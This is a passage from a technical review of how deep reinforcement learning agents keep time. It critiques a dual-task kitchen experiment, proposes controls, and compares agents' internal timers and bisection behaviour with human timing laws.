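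They also describe the two kinds of agent as performing comparably, which is hard to accept for the longest target, 10 steps. At that target, the dual-task agent made only about 53% as many soups as the single-task agent, so each soup took it about 1.9 times as long (1/0.53). The single-task agent needed at least 10 steps per soup for the cooking alone, so the dual-task agent must have averaged at least roughly nine more steps per soup.

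That is more than a disturbed clock would explain. Suppose that an attentional gate passes a fraction a of the pulses during the four steps of the number game and all of them afterwards. For a target T, the response then comes at

4 + (T − 4a) = T + 4(1 − a).

The delay from lost pulses is the same for every target and cannot exceed 4 steps, even if the gate shuts completely. At a target of 10, lost pulses could explain less than half of the lost time, unless the disturbance outlasted the game. The agent may have been slow in other parts of the job or become stuck in some episodes.

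### The search for a timer in the LSTM

Pednekar and colleagues also recorded the 256 numbers in the LSTM's hidden state over 100 time steps and applied principal component analysis, which replaces many related measurements with a few curves that capture most of their variation. The curves rose and fell in complicated patterns, with several peaks for each soup, and reset after each delivery. They clearly carried information about when a trial began and ended, but the researchers found nothing in them that looked like a timer.

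The researchers then used a fast Fourier transform to split the main curve into regular waves of different frequencies. A wave that repeats every 10 steps has a frequency of 0.1 per step. For targets of 7 and 10, the single-task agents had some waves at or above the frequency that matched the target, while the dual-task agents had slower ones. This fits with late responding, but they saw no clear link between the waves and timekeeping.

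The agent's behaviour could easily cause the waves. An agent that makes soup after soup repeats roughly the same sequence of observations and actions, and its hidden state will follow that cycle whether or not anything in it measures time. If the agent takes longer over each soup, the waves slow down. The analysis was also coarse, because with 100 time steps the basic frequencies are 0.01 apart, so the nearest periods to 10 steps are about 9.1 and 11.1.

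Deverett and colleagues trained a recurrent agent to reproduce durations, and it had counter-like activity. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that their agents lacked such activity because timing was only one part of making soup and earned no immediate reward. In *A deep reinforcement learning agent trained for interval timing*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only to produce durations, which should make a timing mechanism easier to find.

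### One agent per condition

The researchers acknowledge that a delayed reward in the dual-task kitchen would bring the experiment closer to human studies, that the four targets cover a narrow range, and that their analysis of the network was preliminary and covered only the LSTM layer. They do not discuss the number of agents or the other possible causes of late checking, which are more serious problems for the claim that the second task disturbed timing.

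The researchers trained eight agents, four for each version of the kitchen, apparently one per target. Their t-tests compared the many oven checks of one agent with those of another, so a very small p-value means that these two particular agents behave differently. Suppose one student produced a hundred intervals in silence and another produced a hundred while comparing numbers. The experimenter could be sure that the second student was slower, but not that comparing numbers was the reason.

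If each trained agent counts as one subject, there are four pairs, and the dual-task agent was later in all four. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁴, or about 0.06. The consistency is suggestive, but all four pairs used the same grid, rewards and training settings, so any fault in the setup could push them all in the same direction.

Luck in training can produce large differences between agents. Every training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the network's initial connections and the random choices made during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained ten agents to control a simulated runner, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average scores during training. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016),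 even though the groups differed only in their seeds.

*A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) suggests treating copies of a network that start from different random connections as different individuals. Using separate groups for the two conditions would then be legitimate. Schweickert and colleagues did this with students in their first experiment, so that habits from memory search alone would not carry over to memory search with timing. However, they had a group of people in each condition and also varied the memory task from trial to trial within the dual-task group.

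### Other ways to be late

The dual-task agents may simply have learned their job less well. Both kinds of agent trained for 100,000 steps, but the dual-task agents had more to learn, and their lower soup output suggests that they had not caught up. Because early checks carry no penalty, the best policy once the number game is over is to stand at the oven and check at every step. A late check therefore means only that the agent missed chances to collect the soup, whereas caution might benefit a person. The entropy bonus probably made this worse by encouraging the agent to wander. By comparison, Pednekar and colleagues set the bonus to zero and trained for 900,000 steps on their basic oven task in Chronocooked.

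The number game also kept the agent away from the oven. Pednekar and colleagues point out that the agent always had time to reach the oven and check at least one step before the target. The walk therefore did not force the agent to be late, but it could still have biased the averages, because the single-task agent could make very early checks that the dual-task agent could not make without giving up points.

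Suppose that, with a target of 7, an agent starts checking the oven at step 3, 5, 7 or 9 equally often, an average of 6. A second agent has the same habits but cannot reach the oven before step 6, so it starts checking at 6, 6, 7 and 9, an average of 7. Its average is one step later even though its sense of time is the same. This bias should shrink for longer targets if the checks cluster around the target, so it is a poor explanation for the very low output at 10 steps.

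Rewards may also have contributed. The number game gave a reward immediately, while soup gave one only after the agent had collected and delivered it, and it is generally easier to train an agent to repeat actions that are rewarded immediately. The researchers don't specify whether each of the four numbers was rewarded separately. If so, the game could earn the agent 4 points for every point from soup. But the agent couldn't play the number game again until it put another onion in the oven, so it still had a reason to collect the soup quickly.

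Real interference between the tasks remains possible. Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, studied networks that use the same internal representations, or patterns of activity, for more than one task. Sharing helps a network learn related tasks but causes interference when the network performs them at the same time. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) connects this to the idea that people have trouble multitasking because tasks compete for specific shared representations, not only for a central supply of attention.

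In the kitchen, the network might represent the current number and the time since the onion went in with overlapping patterns, so seeing a number could alter its record of elapsed time. But overlap alone could just as easily make that record jump ahead as fall behind, and the agent would then go to the oven early. A gate that blocks pulses can only cause delay, so the two explanations predict different results across a large number of agents.

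### A stronger experiment

A better design would train each agent with the number game running on a random half of the cooking trials, then compare the same network's responses with and without the game. Adding the game for an agent trained only on the cooking task would not be a fair test, because unfamiliar input can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to timing. The game should also start at different moments and last for different numbers of steps, so that its end is not a reliable time signal.

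On the other half of the trials, the agent would do a matched filler task. The extra counter would show a symbol for "interact" or "wait" for just as long, and obeying it would earn the same points. The agent would have to stand in the same place and use the same actions, but without comparing numbers. Neither the walk nor being unable to check early could then explain any difference in its oven checks.

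Similar controls already exist for language models. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), researchers had models answer questions about sentences while doing arithmetic, and included a "noisy" single task to separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the extra text. They warn that comparing models with people prematurely can lead researchers to mistake an artifact of the method for a cognitive effect.

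Comparing a number with 5 may be trivial for a network, so the experiment should also include several levels of load. The agent could compare each number with the one shown one, two or three steps before, similar to the letter task that Polti and colleagues gave people. This would increase what the agent must remember while keeping the display and the responses the same. Schweickert and colleagues found that a longer memory list lengthened people's productions, and a comparable gradient in the agents would be more convincing than a single difference between two conditions.

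The researchers should also score the number game. Pednekar and colleagues do not report how accurately their agents played it, and if the numbers from 1 to 10 are equally common, an agent that always waits gets 60% of them right without looking at the counter. In the sentence-comprehension experiment, the language models failed to solve the arithmetic problems when they had to do both tasks, so it is unclear to what extent they were doing both.

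Measuring interference in the other direction requires a version of the kitchen in which the agent does not need to keep time. An oven with a ready light would provide one. If timing and number comparison share a resource, the agent should play the number game less accurately when the light is missing. The ready light also makes it possible to remove delays that have nothing to do with timing:

timing effect = (game − filler, without light) − (game − filler, with light),

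where each term is the average time of the oven check that the researchers count as the response. Suppose the averages without a light are 12.0 steps with the game and 10.5 with the filler, and those with a light are 11.0 and 10.3. The game then delays the agent by 1.5 steps when it has to keep time and by 0.7 when it does not, which leaves 0.8 steps for timing.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how far two models could count while handling another task, and also scored the other task. With control tasks of matched length or size, the average counting limit stayed between 0.90 and 1.03 times its normal value, and the models answered the controls correctly throughout. In each model, one of the more demanding tasks lowered the limit further.

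Early checks also need a penalty, so that the agent has a reason to wait until it expects the soup. But if only early checks are penalised, a second task could make the agent respond later by making its timing less precise, even though its clock runs at the same speed. Suppose the target is 10 steps and the agent avoids most early checks by aiming two standard deviations late. If its timing has a standard deviation of 0.5 steps, it aims for 11. If the second task raises the standard deviation to 1 step, it aims for 12. Penalising early and late checks equally removes this incentive to aim late. One version of the Chronocooked oven comes close, since it reduces the reward for collecting soup on either side of a time window.

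Finally, the experiment needs many trained agents. For each one, the researchers would calculate the timing effect d and then test the average across agents with

t = d̄ / (s / √n),

where d̄ is the average effect, s is its standard deviation across agents and n is the number of trained agents. Running more episodes would make each agent's d more precise but would not increase n.

There is no single right value for n. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, researchers trained agents with 20 seeds in each of eight environments. Averaged over the tasks, the confidence interval was about 90% wide with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. But in two environments it was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Twenty agents would be a sensible start for the kitchen. At 100,000 steps each, they would need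 2 million steps, fewer than the 3.6 million that the four runs of one Chronocooked model took at a single target. Learning both conditions would probably require longer training, though.

With these changes, the explanations predict different results:

| Possible cause of the delay | Game compared with filler, without a ready light | Game compared with filler, with a ready light | Further test |
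|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pulses, as with a gate | Later in nearly every agent | No difference | Delay grows with the length of the game and not with the target |
| Overlapping representations | Later in some agents, earlier in others | No difference in oven checks | Number accuracy may fall when the agent must keep time |
| Too little practice with the number game | Later | Also later | Delay shrinks with more training |
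| Being kept from the oven | No difference | No difference | Very early checks are missing in both conditions |
| Immediate reward for numbers | Later if the game and filler pay differently, otherwise no difference | The same pattern | Delay shrinks when all points arrive with the soup |
| Caution about early checks | Later if the game makes timing less precise | No difference | Delay disappears when early and late checks cost the same |

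If the agent consistently responded late without the ready light but not with it, that would be good evidence that the number game disturbs timing. The agent could have lost pulses or, for example, failed to act on an accurate count. Changing when the game ends would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent loses pulses, a game that ends well before the target time should still delay the response. If it keeps an accurate count but cannot act on it during the game, the response should be late only when the game is still running at the target time.

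## How trained agents keep time without being given a clock

The kitchen agents showed no recognisable timer. Agents that only have to keep time are easier to interpret. Work on them began in 2019, when Deverett and colleagues trained agents to copy time intervals and then examined how the agents did it.

### An agent that counts

The ready-set-go experiment was rebuilt in Psychlab, where an agent can shift its gaze slightly at each time step. A trial begins when the agent looks at a cross in the centre of the screen. A target then appears elsewhere, followed by the "ready" and "set" flashes, and the agent responds by moving its gaze onto the target instead of pressing a key. The interval it has to copy is one of ten, from 10 to 100 frames in steps of 10 (0.17 to 1.67 seconds at 60 frames a second).

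The agent earned a reward if

|t_p − t_s| < γ(α + βt_s),

where t_s is the interval shown and t_p the interval produced. A positive β would allow larger errors on longer intervals, as experimenters do with animals. Deverett and colleagues usually set β to zero and α to 8 frames, so the formula itself did not favour human-like scatter. They reduced γ after every two rewards at a given interval. An interval that the agent often got wrong therefore kept its wider tolerance for longer.

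The recurrent agent, which had an LSTM of 128 units, reproduced all ten intervals almost perfectly. It also reproduced intervals it had not been trained on, including some outside the trained range, so it had learned a general rule rather than ten separate responses.

Principal component analysis reduced the activity of the 128 units to one main curve. The curve rose from "ready" to "set", then took the same amount of time to fall back to its starting level. After a longer interval, it fell from a higher point. An hourglass turned over at "set" would work the same way. Average activity in the parietal cortex of monkeys doing this task looks much the same.

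The agent kept its gaze near the centre during the interval it had to measure. After "set", its gaze drifted steadily toward the target and arrived on time. The falling count may have controlled this drift, but the position of the gaze could also have helped the agent judge how much time was left. Recordings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### An agent that times with its eyes

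The feedforward agent learned more slowly and less accurately, but it is surprising that a network without memory learned at all.

The agent kept time by moving its gaze. After "ready", its gaze moved along a fixed path. What it saw depended on where it was looking, and the network had learned a small eye movement for each view. Because the gaze moved at a regular pace, its position indicated how much time had passed. At "set", the gaze switched to another path that ended at the target, and the point where it switched determined how long it took to get there. The "set" signal was only a brief flash, so being on the new path also had to serve as the record that the flash had happened.

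Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy". Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the environment, as when ants follow a scent trail. Here the agent used traces it had left itself.

Adding units to the feedforward network made little difference, so its errors did not come from a lack of capacity. The learning algorithm mattered more. When the researchers calculated learning updates from stretches of 10 steps instead of 100, the feedforward agent did much worse, but the recurrent agent still performed adequately. This may be because the early movements on a gaze path are rewarded only much later.

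### Human-like errors without a memory

The feedforward agent's productions varied more for longer intervals. Deverett and colleagues fitted their standard deviation with

SD = a + b·t^c

and found a best value of 0.7 for c. The scalar property requires c to be 1 and a to be 0. If a is 0 and c is 0.7, doubling the interval multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.6, and the coefficient of variation (CV) falls by about a fifth. The agent therefore came close to the scalar property without satisfying it.

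People also depart from the scalar property at short durations. In Wearden and Wehrman's key-pressing experiment, the coefficient of variation (CV) fell by 28% between targets of 500 and 1,250 milliseconds. An exponent of 0.7 would give a fall of 24% over the same range. The tasks differ and the calculation ignores the parameter a, but the agent's departure from the scalar property is roughly as large as the human one.

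The agent with no internal clock also made the shortest intervals too long and the longest too short, as people do. The Bayesian model of human timing, with its two noise settings, approximately fitted these data. This agent's mistakes were more human-like than those of the recurrent agent, which made too few errors for much of a comparison.

Deverett and colleagues warn that such models have poor identifiability, which means that different assumptions about the underlying process can produce nearly the same data. Their own feedforward agent is an example, because its network does not store the noisy impression of the interval that the model assumes. One could treat the position of the gaze at "set" as that impression and suppose that small errors in the eye movements add up along the path, which would make longer intervals noisier. The model might then describe the agent's behaviour fairly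 well, but it would not be evidence of an internal memory.

The gaze paths are strong evidence for this account of the feedforward agent, because it had nowhere else to store the elapsed time. Deverett and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would still be useful. While the agent is measuring the interval, an experimenter could move its gaze forward along its path by the distance it normally covers in five frames. If the agent reads time from position, it should then respond about five frames late. The recurrent agent should be much less affected.

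### Rats that move to keep time

The agent makes humanlike errors while timing intervals by eye movement, and animals also use movement to keep time. Deverett and colleagues compare their agent with rats that filled a target interval with highly stereotyped movements in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015). In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (2022), rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Over about a month of training, each rat developed its own routine of movements that took roughly the right amount of time to fill the gap between presses.

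A routine could accompany timing without being used to keep time. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2014), in *Ongoing behavior predicts perceptual report of interval duration*, filmed rodents while they judged whether intervals were short or long. The animals developed regular sequences of movements, and an animal's movements early in a trial often predicted its answer. This links movement to the judgement, although an internal clock that ran fast on some trials could have changed both.

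Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which rats on a motorised treadmill had to wait a fixed time before approaching a reward. Most learned a routine that used the length and direction of the belt to bring them to the reward on time, and they were less accurate on trials when they departed from this routine. New rats trained on a version of the task that prevented the routine never became as accurate as the first group.

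Movement is also hard to rule out as an aid to timing. *Bidirectional Cerebellar Control of Suprasecond Timing in Rats* (2026) reports that blocking output from part of the cerebellum shifted when rats stopped waiting, but could not rule out that licking and chewing played a role. People also time some intervals more precisely when they move during them. The feedforward agent may therefore use a strategy similar to one that animals use. This does not make it a model of the people in the ready-set-go experiment, because the rat studies do not show how those people kept time.

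### Time cells, ramping cells and oscillations

Later researchers looked inside recurrent agents for kinds of activity that neuroscientists had found in brains. Time cells are neurons that each become active at a particular moment after an event, so a group of them marks successive moments. Ramping cells become steadily more or less active as time passes.

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, searched for both in LSTM agents with 128 units. They trained 50 agents on a timing task, which was to decide which of two stimuli had lasted longer. They trained another 50 on a memory task with no timing in it. Those agents saw a stimulus on the left or right and, after a delay of 40 steps, had to choose the other side. The search used criteria from animal research:

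1. Switch off learning, record each unit for 5,000 episodes and average its activity at each time step. The result is the unit's tuning curve.
2. Fit a straight line to the curve. A correlation of at least 0.9 makes the unit a candidate ramping cell.
3. Calculate how much the unit's activity reveals about the time, after subtracting the line if the unit ramps. If the result is higher than for 99% of shuffled copies of the data, the unit is a candidate time cell.
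4. Keep only units whose curves on odd and even trials agree better than chance.

The measure in step 3 is

I = Σ p(t) λ(t) log₂(λ(t)/λ),

where λ(t) is the unit's average activity at time t, λ is its overall average and p(t) is the share of the recording spent at time t. A unit that is equally active throughout scores 0. One with an activity of 1 at a single step out of ten, and 0 otherwise, scores 0.1 × 1 × log₂(10), or about 0.33. The test does not require such a narrow peak, however. Any bump or dip that comes at the same moment on every trial can beat the shuffled data.

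Lin and colleagues found time cells and ramping cells in both tasks, with more ramping cells in the timing task. When they applied the criteria to untrained networks, almost every unit counted as a time cell and none counted as a ramping cell. An LSTM's activity keeps changing even when its input stays constant, and if the activity changes in the same way on every trial, it carries information about time.

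In 2019, Deverett and colleagues gave one agent an LSTM with random connections that training could not change. The agent still learned to copy intervals as well as the ordinary recurrent agent did. The random network already produced activity that changed with time, so the rest of the agent only had to learn to read time from that activity.

Ramping cells need a different explanation. These agents learn both to choose actions and to predict future reward, which counts for less the further away it is. In Lin and colleagues' agents, each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 1%, so a reward of 1 was worth about 0.67 from 40 steps away and 0.82 from 20. A network that predicts this value has to produce a rising signal during the delay, whether or not the task involves timing. When the researchers used separate networks for the two jobs, ramping cells appeared in the network that predicted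 reward and were almost absent from the one that chose actions, where activity rose and fell repeatedly.

Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, found repeating activity of this kind in an agent that watched a video and had to mark every fourth frame. The agent gained a point for each correct mark and lost one for each wrong or missed mark. A Fourier transform showed that activity in most of the LSTM's 256 units rose and fell once every four steps. The units that most influenced the "mark" action had the largest swings. In another version, the task began only when a red frame appeared, and so did the strong four-step rhythm. Agents that had to mark every second, third or fifth frame developed matching rhythms.

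The trained agent scored 5 out of 5 on a blank video. Every frame was identical, so the agent could not have used the images to keep time, which is how the 2019 feedforward agent did it. Something inside the LSTM must have repeated every four steps. But agents trained from the start on blank, unchanging or random frames never learned the task. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that the agent needed a coherent, changing scene to develop its timing, but no longer needed one after training. They cautiously compare this to daily biological rhythms, which evolved under sunlight and persist in constant darkness.

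They also see a resemblance to the striatal beat frequency model, a theory in which cells deep in the brain detect when many cortical oscillations peak together. An important difference is that the oscillations keep their own frequencies in that theory, but took on the target's frequency in the agent.

It is also unclear whether the agent had an oscillator. A counter that went 0, 1, 2, 3 and then reset would repeat every four steps, so its strongest wave would have the same frequency. With only four points in each cycle, the Fourier transform is poor evidence for one mechanism over the other. Deverett and colleagues' agent timed one interval per trial and did not need a repeating signal, so the two studies may have found similar counters in different tasks.

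Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, show how a single mechanism can produce all three patterns. A state-space model is a recurrent design that comes from control theory. In their version, each unit holds a complex number, which one can picture as the hand of a clock. When there is no input, the unit follows

h(t + 1) = λh(t),

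where λ is a fixed complex number of size 1, so the hand turns by the same angle at each step. The unit's recorded activity is the hand's horizontal position.

Suppose a delay lasts 30 steps and a hand takes 60 steps to complete a turn. If the hand starts pointing right, it ends pointing left, and its activity falls steadily from 1 to −1, as in a ramping cell. If it starts a quarter-turn earlier, its activity rises from 0 to a peak at step 15 and then returns to 0, as in a time cell. A hand that completes a turn every 6 steps produces an oscillation. These "cell types" differ only in the hand's speed and starting position.

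Lu and colleagues trained agents with this design to pick the longest of three stimuli, and they chose correctly 88.1% of the time. During the delays between stimuli, when the agents had to remember durations but had no stimulus to time, 21.0% of the units were time cells and 61.8% were ramping cells, by criteria adapted from the same animal research.

### Whether agents use these units

A unit can carry information about time without affecting what the agent does. Lin and colleagues trained a linear decoder to estimate elapsed time from the LSTM's activity on trials the agent got right. The decoder worked equally well on trials the agent got wrong. If poor timekeeping in these units had caused the mistakes, the decoder should have done worse on those trials. An earlier study of the rat striatum found a similar separation between the elapsed time that neurons encoded and the animal's judgement.

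A unit may also track something that merely changes with time. In another version of the memory task, the agent could walk around a small arena during the delay. Some units still looked like time cells, but when the researchers scrambled time, stimulus and location in turn, only scrambling location significantly reduced the information in the units. An agent that walks the same route on each trial will be in the same place at the same point in each delay, so a unit that responds to place will seem to respond to time.

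Neuroscientists often test what a group of cells does by destroying it. Lin and colleagues imitated this in a network in two ways. To lesion units, they held them at zero throughout the trial, which also altered the activity of the remaining units. To silence units, they let the LSTM run normally and hid those units only from the layers that predict reward and choose actions. They started with 5 units and increased the number to 125.

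Disabling time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units caused similar drops in performance in both the memory and timing tasks. It took many more silenced units than lesioned units to reduce performance. The units therefore seem to matter largely because they help keep the whole network's activity on its usual path. However, time and ramping cells made up a much larger share of these networks than of animal brains, so a random selection would have included many of them, and the comparison was not well suited to finding a special role for either kind.

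Lu and colleagues compared agents that had time cells before training with agents that did not. Their standard agent starts from HiPPO, a mathematical method for setting the units' starting values so that together they keep a compressed record of past input. HiPPO produces a sequence of time cells before any training, as do several other sets of starting values with a range of rotation speeds, but random values and values without rotation do not. The researchers measured how well the units covered a 30-step delay by counting the steps at which at least one active unit reached its peak.

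| Starting values | Steps covered before training | Steps covered after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPPO | 13.7 | 13.5 | 88.1% |
| Evenly spaced rotation speeds | 21.0 | 8.5 | 65.6% |
| Decay only, no rotation | 1.0 | 2.5 | 86.8% |
| Random | 2.1 | 2.6 | 86.9% |

Agents with almost no sequence of time cells did nearly as well as the standard agent, and the agents with the fullest sequence at the start did worst. The sequence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success in this task.

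Starting from the HiPPO structure helped agents adapt to longer delays. The researchers trained agents with 30-step delays, then lengthened the delays and retrained only the layers that read the units. Agents that started from HiPPO recovered some of their accuracy. Those that started from random values fell to chance at delays of 175 steps or more and did not recover.

Lesions gave a more specific result in this agent than in the LSTM. Its 50 units were ordered from fastest to slowest rotation. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed roughly the 20 fastest units, but fell sharply as soon as they began removing units from the slow end, where the time and ramping cells were. The agent therefore depended on its slow units as a group. Lu and colleagues think these units let it bridge the delays. If so, the lesions may have damaged its memory of the earlier stimuli rather than its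 timing. Removing one unit at a time did little harm, and the two units whose loss reduced accuracy most were not part of the time-cell sequence.

The clearest evidence that time cells can help comes from an agent built with them. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, gave an agent one layer of units that decay at different rates and a second layer that turns their activity into a sequence of time cells. Agents without the second layer were worse at learning a timing task in a three-dimensional maze. Since the decaying units already hold much the same record of the past, the time cells probably helped by making that record easier to use. This result does not show that an ordinary LSTM depends on the time cells that appear in it without being built in.

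Removing units is an imprecise test, because a network with missing parts can fail for many reasons. Changing the time that the units encode would be more precise. In Pednekar and colleagues' agent, for example, an experimenter could replace the activity of the most strongly oscillating units with their activity from one step later in the cycle. If the agent relies on those units to keep time, it should mark the video one frame early, and the same change to an equal number of other units should have less effect. Pednekar and colleagues don't report trying this or removing units.

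## Testing agents against the quantitative laws of human timing

Pednekar and colleagues built Chronocooked, a benchmark that measures agents' responses and tests whether they match human timing quantitatively. Finding time cells and ramping cells inside an agent does not show that its responses follow the laws of human timing.

### A kitchen with no clock

In most earlier studies, the agents had some help with timing. Either the reward depended on responding at the right moment or something in the environment changed as time passed.

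In Chronocooked, an agent receives the layout of the kitchen, its own position, what it is carrying and the state of the oven, but not how long the oven has been on. It earns 1 point for delivering soup and nothing for any earlier step. In the two core tasks, the reward is the same whenever the agent delivers the soup, but training discounts future reward by 1% per step, which slightly favours speed. An episode ends when the agent delivers its soup or after 200 steps.

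Pednekar and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, all of which process the kitchen grid with a small convolutional neural network (CNN), a feedforward design common in image recognition. The first has only the CNN, so it has no memory. The second adds an LSTM. The third instead adds a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), in which each unit's activity moves gradually toward a level set by its inputs, somewhat like a biological neuron's.

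The recurrent agents had 8, 125 or 256 memory units. At each size, the LSTM had four times as many adjustable values in its recurrent layer as the CTRNN (329,728 against 82,432 for 256 units). The researchers trained each model four times for every setting, with different initial connections, and tested it from about eight to twelve starting positions.

### Scalar timing in the fixed-interval task

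The fixed-interval task works like the single-task kitchen, and the response is again the first oven check that leads to collecting the soup. The targets were 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 steps. Pednekar and colleagues split the scalar property, which psychologists first described in animals and people, into three tests:

- **Mean accuracy:** the average response rises in a straight line with the target and stays close to it.
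- **Growing scatter:** the standard deviation rises in a straight line with the average response.
- **Constant CV:** the standard deviation divided by the average does not change with the target.

An agent can pass the test of growing scatter but fail the test of constant CV. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.4 steps plus 7% of the average, it rises in a straight line, but the CV falls from 0.17 at 4 steps to 0.09 at 24 because the fixed 0.4 steps are a smaller fraction of a longer interval. The LSTM with 256 units behaved almost exactly like this.

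The table gives the average first oven check for the four larger recurrent models, with the CV in brackets.

| Target | LSTM, 125 units | LSTM, 256 units | CTRNN, 125 units | CTRNN, 256 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.98 (0.13) | 3.96 (0.17) | 2.52 (0.57) | 1.97 (0.83) |
| 6 | 5.62 (0.22) | 5.90 (0.12) | 3.71 (0.51) | 4.56 (0.23) |
| 9 | 9.02 (0.11) | 8.67 (0.11) | 2.86 (1.12) | 6.78 (0.32) |
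| 12 | 11.46 (0.19) | 11.96 (0.12) | 7.14 (0.51) | 8.83 (0.37) |
| 18 | 18.19 (0.13) | 17.12 (0.09) | 13.03 (0.28) | 12.53 (0.23) |
| 24 | 22.75 (0.12) | 23.73 (0.09) | 18.92 (0.22) | 16.92 (0.24) |

No model passed all three tests. Both CTRNNs checked too early at every target. The LSTM with 256 units failed the test for constant CV, and its average differed significantly from the target at 9 and 18 steps.

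The LSTM with 125 units came closest. It passed both tests of scatter and failed on mean accuracy only because its average differed significantly from the 6-step target, by 0.38 steps, and from the 24-step target, by 1.25 steps. People might fail this test too. *Scalar properties in human timing* (Wearden and Lejeune, 2007) reviewed many experiments and found that people often depart from mean accuracy when they reproduce, produce or estimate durations.

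This agent's CV averaged 0.15 over the six targets. Wearden and Lejeune cite human data in which the CV also stayed close to 0.15, for intervals from half a second to 32 seconds. However, the two figures measure different kinds of scatter. The human figure describes repeated attempts at the same interval, while each of the agent's figures comes from 48 oven checks by four separately trained networks, which started from different places in the kitchen. A network that always waited 9 steps after starting in one corner and 11 after starting in another would add to this scatter even if its timing had no noise.

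### An internal timer or a routine

The CNN's average first check came less than one step after the oven started, whatever the target. Like the kitchen agent without its LSTM, it kept trying the oven instead of timing the soup. The larger recurrent agents waited, but they could have done so by making a fixed series of movements, much as a person might tap a finger ten times.

To separate these possibilities, Pednekar and colleagues listed the actions an agent took while the soup cooked and counted how many different sequences it used across its starting positions. A single sequence, such as always moving up and down in the same pattern before checking the soup, suggests that the agent uses those movements to keep time. The larger recurrent agents used many different sequences, which the researchers took as evidence of an internal timer.

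The measure can mislead in both directions. An agent that stood still for nine steps and then checked the oven would always have the same sequence, so it would seem to be timing by movement. But it would have to be keeping time internally, because its view would not change while it waited. An agent with many sequences might seem to be keeping time internally when it had actually learned a separate routine for each starting position. A more direct test would be to move the agent to another square while it waits. If it times by its movements, it should then check the oven at the wrong time.

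### Choosing between short and long

The bisection kitchen has two delivery counters. During training, the soup cooks for either a short or a long duration (the anchors), and the oven signals when the soup is ready. The agent earns a point by taking the soup to the counter assigned to that duration. After training, the researchers tested each agent on durations ranging from a single step to the long anchor plus four steps. Durations between the anchors have no correct answer, so the agent's choice of counter depends on how it extends what it has learned.

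For each duration, P(long) is the proportion of delivered soups that went to the "long" counter. The researchers fitted these values with the same logistic function that describes human bisection data. Its midpoint is the bisection point (BP), and k again sets how gradual the change is. The durations that give 25% and 75% "long" answers are t₂₅ = BP − k ln 3 and t₇₅ = BP + k ln 3. The Weber ratio, which is the Weber fraction for a bisection task, is therefore

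(t₇₅ − t₂₅) / BP = 2k ln 3 / BP.

If the anchors are 4 and 12 steps and the best fit has a BP of 7.2 and a k of 0.8, then t₂₅ is about 6.3, t₇₅ is about 8.1 and the Weber ratio is 0.24.

The bisection point can be compared with two midpoints. The arithmetic mean of 4 and 12 steps is 8, which is 4 steps from each. The geometric mean is √(4 × 12), or about 6.9, which is about 1.7 times 4, just as 12 is about 1.7 times 6.9. A bisection point of 7.2 is 0.90 times the arithmetic mean and 1.04 times the geometric mean. With anchors this close together, it is hard to tell which midpoint an agent is following.

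Pednekar and colleagues trained agents on 14 pairs of anchors, ranging from 6 and 8 steps to 2 and 32 steps. Among runs that learned to deliver soup, 75% to 100% of those using recurrent models with 125 or 256 units succeeded at bisection, and these models' curves had the S shape seen in human experiments. With only 8 units, most runs never learned to deliver soup.

The CNN delivered soup in every run but succeeded at bisection in only 8.3%, and its responses jumped abruptly from "short" to "long" instead of changing gradually. The researchers link its few, surprising successes to temporal-difference learning, in which an agent learns to predict later rewards from earlier situations. But that learning happens during training and doesn't give the network a memory it can use when the soup is ready. The agent may have walked a regular path while the soup cooked and used its position to tell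 how much time had passed, much as Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent used its gaze. The kitchen has only a few squares, which would make this strategy hard to learn.

### Where people and agents place the midpoint

The human patterns come from *Human performance on the temporal bisection task* (2010), in which Kopec and Brody combined 148 experiments from 18 studies. No earlier model could account for all the patterns in these data, so they proposed a two-step decision model that can. Several of the patterns depend on the spread, the ratio of the long anchor to the short one.

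| Pattern | People | LSTM agents | CTRNN agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP divided by arithmetic mean, as spread grows | Stays below 1 and falls slightly, to about 0.9 | Starts near 1 and falls much further | Starts below 1 and falls much further |
| BP divided by geometric mean, as spread grows | Rises from below 1 to above 1 (r = 0.88) | Rises weakly, to about 1.2 at most (r = 0.31) | Rises weakly, to about 1.2 at most (r = 0.25) |
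| Weber ratio, as spread grows | Rises (r = 0.32) | Rises (r = 0.67) | Rises (r = 0.56) |
| Weber ratio for longer anchors with a spread of 2 | No correlation (r = 0.02) | No significant correlation (r = −0.23) | No significant correlation (r = −0.25) |

The bisection point therefore follows the arithmetic mean in people but stays near the geometric mean in the agents. The difference is clearest when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of 3 and 24 steps, the human bisection point would be about 12 steps (0.9 times the arithmetic mean), and the agent's would be about 10 (1.2 times the geometric mean). After 11 steps, a person who fits the human pattern would lean toward "short", but the agent would lean toward "long". A robot that used its own sense of time to predict a cook's judgement would get this case wrong.

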